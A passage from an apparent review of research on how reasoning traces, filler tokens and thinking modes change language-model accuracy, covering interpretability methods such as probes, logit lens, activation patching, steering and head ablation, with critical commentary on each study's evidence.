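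Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on traces that stopped after one candidate answer or after six. The longer traces improved final accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Training on traces full of checking seems to have made the models better at solving problems rather than at correcting their answers.

More recent results vary by model. In *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 4.5% for its first answers to 15.9% for its final ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose only from 42.2% to 42.8%. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changes of approach partway through a trace were rare and usually went with lower accuracy. A struggling model may change its approach more often, so this doesn't show that the changes caused the lower accuracy.

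### When wrong answers agree

Researchers can study errors without reading the traces. Althoubi asked how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it wrong four times, answering "12" three times and "15" once. Three of the six possible pairs of wrong answers match, so the probability of a match is 0.5.

Thinking raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks). For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Models get fewer questions wrong when thinking, and the ones they still get wrong may be unusual, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions that each mode had got wrong at least twice. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

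One explanation is that thinking removes random errors, such as arithmetic mistakes, and leaves systematic ones, such as misreading the question. But a model that made several attempts within its trace and kept the most common answer would produce the same pattern. If half of its short attempts gave the same wrong answer, a fifth were right and the rest were scattered across other answers, it would settle on that wrong answer almost every time. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's wrong answers with thinking on match its most common answers with thinking off.

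On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts gained about a quarter of the points still available, whether or not the models reasoned. One might expect voting to help less when errors agree, but Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which most attempts are wrong.

### Solving different questions

A model can fail questions with thinking on that it solves with thinking off. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B in both modes on HiToM, a benchmark about what characters believe about one another's beliefs. At the hardest level, with four layers of belief, the model solved 58 questions in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with it off. If thinking only added ability, that last group should be close to empty. As with Senthil Kumar's instructions, the net gain was small (10 questions) although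 many individual results changed. Gong and colleagues concluded that the two modes have complementary strengths.

Repeated runs in a single mode would show how many of these changes are random. Some may also be due to a length limit, because Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the amount of English text that fits within that cap. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They took this as evidence that long reasoning harms performance on such questions, but accuracy would also rise if the cap had been cutting off traces before the model answered. Qwen3-32B may likewise have solved some questions only without thinking because, with thinking on, it reached the cap before answering.

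## Looking inside the model

Apart from an occasional check against activations, all the evidence so far comes from the model's behaviour. Researchers with an open-weight model can record its activations and change them while it runs, which lets them test explanations that fit the scores equally well.

### Reading activations and changing them

| Method | What researchers do | Question that behaviour leaves open |
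|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something, such as the final answer, from activations | Did the model have the answer before it wrote it? |
| Logit lens | Take the model's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, and apply it to an earlier layer | What did the model compute at positions where the text is only dots? |
| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | Does the answer depend on those values? |
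| Steering | Add a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations as the model writes | Could the base model already do what the trained model does? |
| Ablation of attention heads | Switch off some of the components through which one position reads from others | Which parts of the text does the model rely on? |

The logit lens works because each layer adds its result to a running total. Halfway through the model, the total is already partly in the format that the last step takes as input, so applying that step early often produces sensible words.

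Probes and the logit lens only read activations, so they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Patching, steering and ablation change the computation, so they can show an effect. But a model may fail after such a change because the change damaged it, so careful studies include a control of similar size, such as switching off the same number of random heads.

### Intermediate values in a row of dots

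Filler tokens raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on several tasks, but the scores couldn't show whether the models used the extra positions to work on the question. *Reading Between the Dots* looked for signs of that work inside both models.

In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the position that produces the answer directed at most 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler dots, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while the dots received 13% when there were ten of them and 18% when there were 100. In the middle layers, the dots directed 5–12% of their attention to the question. Information therefore seems to pass from the question through the dots to the answer. Attention alone can't establish this, because it shows which positions the model reads from but not what information it gets from them.

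In one question, the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). On questions like this, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to add them, which its accuracy alone could not have shown.

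The researchers compared how the model solved systems of equations with dots, with a written trace, and with neither. With neither, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values spread over the dots but kept the same order across layers. With a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is what one would expect if dots add width but no depth, but it is a visual comparison on a single task, and the researchers don't claim more for it.

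To test whether the answer depended on the values stored at the 100 dots, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. While the model answered one question, they replaced these values with those from the other, the donor question. The donor question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. But the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when it had got the donor question right and the other one wrong.

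The dots may contribute more than the small share of swaps suggests, because the original question is still in the prompt. The answer position can read it directly, which can counteract the transplanted values. On systems of equations, a transplant moved the donor's answer from 236th to 15th place and changed the model's answer 35% of the time, but only 6.4% of all cases ended in the donor's answer. Most of the changes therefore disrupted the original calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

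The best evidence combines the two methods. On questions with two facts, transplanting all the filler moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens most often detected the first number moved it up by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12. The positions where the lens most often detected the number therefore had most of the effect on the answer.

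The researchers usually knew which numbers to look for, so they also tested whether someone could read the hidden steps without knowing them. They asked a language model to guess the intermediate values from the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler. Its top two guesses included those values in 82 to 94% of correctly answered examples, depending on the task and model. On two-fact questions, success with DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4% when the researchers left only numbers in the list, because names of elements had helped the guessing model pick the right ones.

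### Filler that cannot read the question

Filler can also help without any such relay. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from reading the question, Qwen3-235B kept almost all of its small gain on multiplication. Filler raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.630 without the block and by 0.641 with it, making that answer nearly twice as probable in both cases.

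A higher score with filler can therefore have at least two internal causes, and a similar gain in another model could come from either.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to locate the benefit by patching. When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, filler made of animal names helped it more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers. They ran the model with the Fibonacci filler, copied in one layer's activations from the animal-name run, and measured how much of the performance difference this recovered. Separately, they trained probes to read the correct answer from the filler.

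| Layer | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the difference recovered by patching | 95% | 114% | 40% | −6% |
| Accuracy of a probe on animal names (chance is 20%) | 20% | 67% | 65% | 69% |

They concluded that the benefit begins in the early layers. But at layer 0, the activations contain little more than the identity of each filler token, so copying them is nearly the same as swapping the filler. The probe could not decode the answer at layer 0, yet patching there recovered almost the whole difference. As they acknowledge, early activations may influence later computation without containing any of the solution.

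The decline in the higher layers is more informative. Patching no longer helped by layer 70, so the rest of the model had probably already extracted the information it used from the filler. The probe could still decode the answer at layer 90, even though changing the activations there brought no benefit.

### How a written list helps a model count

Internal evidence can also help show whether the content of a trace matters. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long passage. With thinking off, median accuracy across 12 model comparisons in passages of about 1,000 tokens was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for 20. Averaged over all counts and passage lengths, thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

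To explain the gain, they looked at the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. With thinking off, certain heads spread their attention over all the records when the model gave its total. With thinking on, the model listed the records one by one, and certain heads focused on the next record to be listed. In one example, about 90% of a head's attention to the records went to the next one.

They then switched off the heads that showed this pattern most strongly:

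| Increase in failures with thinking on (points) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the next record, selected heads off | 60 | 80 |
| Listing the next record, random heads off | 10 | 7 |
| Giving the right total, selected heads off | 100 | 100 |
| Giving the right total, random heads off | 37 | 57 |

The selected heads clearly matter for finding the next record. The result for the total is less specific, since random damage also caused many failures. A total depends on every step of the list, so even slight damage can cause an error at many points.

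Next, they tested whether the model keeps track of its place in the list. They used lists without numbers so that the model could not just read the last number. After the model had listed three records, for example, they replaced its activations at the end of the third with those from the end of the fourth in another run. The model then usually skipped the fourth record and listed the fifth. Across several positions, Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When they copied in the model's own unaltered activations instead, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so twice.

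Shan and colleagues interpret this as an internal counter. A simpler possibility is that the copied activations identified the last record listed, and the model used that to find the next one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the activations carried both the count and the content of the record. Copying activations from the same position in a list of different records could distinguish between the two explanations.

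In the experiment most relevant to content, researchers kept the finished list and erased activations before the model gave its total. Erasing the activations for the records in the original passage left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing those for the list reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%, respectively. By that point, these models were using the list and no longer needed the passage.

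Unlike the accuracy gain, this shows where the final answer comes from. But erasing the list removes both the words and the model's internal values at those positions. To test the words alone, one could give the model the written list in a fresh run, without the passage.

A small training experiment suggests that written lists alone can produce this way of counting. Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer models from scratch to count characters in short passages, one with lists and one without, using ordinary next-token training. The model with lists reached 95% accuracy and developed heads that focused on one item at a time. The model without lists levelled off at 21% and developed heads that spread their attention.

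### When does the model have its answer?

For some questions, the final answer seems to be available long before the trace ends. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from partial traces. They trained a probe on the activations, forced the model to answer early, and asked another language model whether the text so far had settled on an answer. An ordinary probe, which reads a single position, did little better than chance, so they used one that combines all the positions so far and learns which to weight most.

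On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, but the reader of the text did so only later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace, where zero means they rose together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
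|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call a trace performative if the model keeps writing out its reasoning after becoming confident of an answer. In about 41% of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. Signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking, were less than half as common per step in those traces as in the others. But the study found that neither shifts in the probe's confidence nor changes of mind in the text consistently came first.

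Part of the gap in the table arises because the method put the reader at a disadvantage. The reader had to decline if the text had not yet reached an answer, while the probe always guessed. A model that is confident early may also be using the rest of the trace to check its answer.

The average is also weak evidence about why thinking raises scores. The probe predicts the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. If the model has settled 90 of 100 answers from the start, any gain must come from the other ten, where the early prediction fails. Stopping a trace once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. So most of the text was unnecessary for most questions, but it may still have been essential for a few.

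Forced answers gave much the same results as the probe, and anyone who can edit a trace can collect them without reading activations. The probe's main advantage here is that it takes little enough compute to run at every token and doesn't interrupt the model.

Activations seem to add more for identifying which steps of a trace matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) called a step important if the model could no longer reliably reach the right answer without it. Probes trained on activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while a language model reading the same text reached at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations came from the step and the text before it, so the signal was present before the model had written anything that depended on the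 step.

The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled steps, while the reader had no training for the task. Text classifiers trained for the task performed between the two. The labels also came from a procedure that used the model's internal signals, although Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels as a control.

That procedure is less impressive than the probes. It ranked steps by their influence on later text and removed as many as it could. For a seven-billion-parameter model on one set of competition problems, it left 27.0% of the steps. Trying the steps in an order chosen by a language model left 41.4%, while a random order left 29.2%. Most of the procedure's advantage over the language model therefore came from the language model choosing a worse order than random.

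### Steering a base model

Researchers who gave base models many attempts disagreed about whether RLVR teaches new methods or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. Steering tests this more directly. If the base model already has the methods, steering it at the right moments should make it use them.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They used a small network to sort sentences from each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's activations. A category might cover checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then learned a direction that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.

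In the final test, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two would have chosen different tokens, the software found the category that best matched the reasoning model's activations and steered the base model in that direction. The measure of success was

gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

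Three of the pairs started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500 they gave these results:

| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

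Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but that average seems to include QwQ-32B, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

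The controls rule out some simpler explanations. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20 and 28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did on its own. The learned directions also can't contain the answers to individual problems, because there are only a handful of them and they are applied to only 5 to 12% of tokens.

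However, the steered model relied heavily on the reasoning model, which processed every line to identify where its own output would have differed and to select the type of correction. A student whose tutor says "check that step" at the right moments may solve many more problems, but knowing when to check may be most of what the student lacked. "Learning when" could therefore be a substantial new ability.

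The average of 76% also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it includes two very small models with small gaps to close. One of them scored slightly higher when steered than the reasoning model did, which was possible partly because the steered model always chose its most probable token, while the reasoning model sampled at random. For the 7B and 32B models, steering recovered only 49 to 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks.

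Another possible explanation for the low figure for distilled models is writing style. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs and may keep writing much as the base model does. A distilled model copies a different model's style, so its output may differ from the base model's more often for reasons unrelated to its methods. In the 32B comparison, the software steered 23 to 24% of tokens for the distilled model and about 12% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues accept that their technique may have failed to find the right directions.

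### Information that the model may not use

When the counting models ran with thinking off, their activations contained information that the models may not have used. Shan and colleagues could predict a record's place in the count from the activations at that record, explaining 91% of the variance for Qwen and 83% for Gemma. But when they pushed the activations along the direction they had used for the prediction, the models' totals didn't reliably rise or fall as intended.

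Similar activations are no better a guide. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of models answering directly with those of models answering after a trace. They broke the activations into many small features, then removed those that appeared in both cases. This often lowered the probability of the answer, so the shared features did matter. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. When the overlap was above its median, the effect was also above its median only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

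A mechanism researchers find may also be only one of several. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B ten worked examples and used random numbers as filler, then blocked the filler from reading one part of the prompt at a time. Blocking the examples lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 66.1%, and blocking the question made no clear difference. If the same information can travel by several routes, researchers learn little from blocking one, and more than one circuit could fit the results.

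Researchers can sometimes recover what looks like hidden knowledge without internal access. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said yes to all 1,200 and scored exactly 50%, because half of them did follow. Yet a probe on its activations scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

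The model's own output contained most of this information. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one in 89% of comparisons, but it was always above the threshold for answering "yes", so the model gave that answer every time. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to activations. Four worked examples in the prompt shifted the preferences in the same way and raised accuracy to 82%.

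For reasoning models, this resembles the problem with answer extractors. If thinking made a model less inclined to say yes, its score could rise even though it had become no better at recognising valid conclusions. Researchers can check for this by adjusting the threshold for saying yes with thinking off before they measure the gain. They need the probabilities of the possible answers, but not the activations.

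Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the output probabilities to distinguish three cases. If both rank the answers well, the threshold is the problem. If only the probe does, the information isn't reaching the output. If neither does, the model probably hasn't worked out the answer. On long paths through a grid, neither did much better than chance, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge.

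### Is reasoning latent?

How researchers weigh this evidence depends on what they think reasoning is. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses: reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states, with the trace as a partial report; it happens mainly in the written steps; or most gains come from extra computation, whatever form it takes. Wang argues for the first as the default assumption.

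The case for written steps is good when the answer has to be produced from them, as when a separate program carries out a model's written plan. In the counting study, the model was not forced to depend on its text, yet erasing the list destroyed the answer. Wang replies that ordinary traces often leave out what influenced the answer, and that a model can commit to an answer before writing it.

Wang cites three pieces of evidence for the extra-computation hypothesis, namely the proofs that written tokens allow more sequential steps, the gains from sampling and searching, and the small models that learned to use dots. The dots support the hypothesis less well than Wang suggests, because the hypothesis is about serial computation and dots add only parallel computation. Wang's main objection to the hypothesis is that extra computation can explain why more tokens help, but not why changing particular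 internal states should alter the answer.

The argument for crediting internal states is that they show early signs of the answer, and that some interventions improve reasoning without a written trace. But the early signs are most common on easy questions, and changing a written step also changes the internal states that follow, because the model computes them from the text. A long serial problem needs both the written steps and the internal states, so it makes little sense to credit only one.

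The main objection to all three cases is that few studies match computation. Many internal interventions, like prompts that ask for a trace, also change how much the model computes or writes. Wang concedes this and proposes a design with six conditions, which are an unaltered baseline and the five in this table:

| Factor | Targeted change | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Alter the meaning of a relevant step | Equally long text without that content |
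| Internal states | Alter activations that carry an intermediate result | A comparable change to other activations |
| Computation | Add computation without targeting either | None |

The researcher also has to say in advance which results would count against each hypothesis. A fair comparison has to count everything that uses computation, including extra samples and calls to a checking program, and not just match lengths.

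Wang then compared methods of all three kinds using equal amounts of compute. Methods that acted on internal states did best on GSM8K, by 1.9 points. Written plans did best on questions that required combining several documents, by 2.3 points, and extra search did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4. No method was clearly best on programming. On GSM8K, disrupting the internal states thought to carry the solution lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a comparable disruption elsewhere.

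These results support a mixed answer better than they support the paper's title. The leads are small. Written plans won in the test with documents, but the set-up partly determined that result because the answer had to depend on the written plan. Different kinds of method won on the two mathematics benchmarks, even though both require several steps.

### Models that outsiders can't open

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a model they can reach only through a provider's interface. Claude and Gemini models showed some of the largest gains from filler on arithmetic, but nobody outside Anthropic and Google can check whether those models store intermediate values at the filler positions.

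Even with full access to a model, it is hard to judge how it solved a particular problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition in which entrants know that a model has solved an olympiad problem and must predict, from its internal workings, whether it would also solve altered versions. In early tests with an eight-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right about 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence as it wrote its trace reached about 69%.

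Open-weight models are an uncertain substitute for closed ones, since filler appears to help DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B in different ways.
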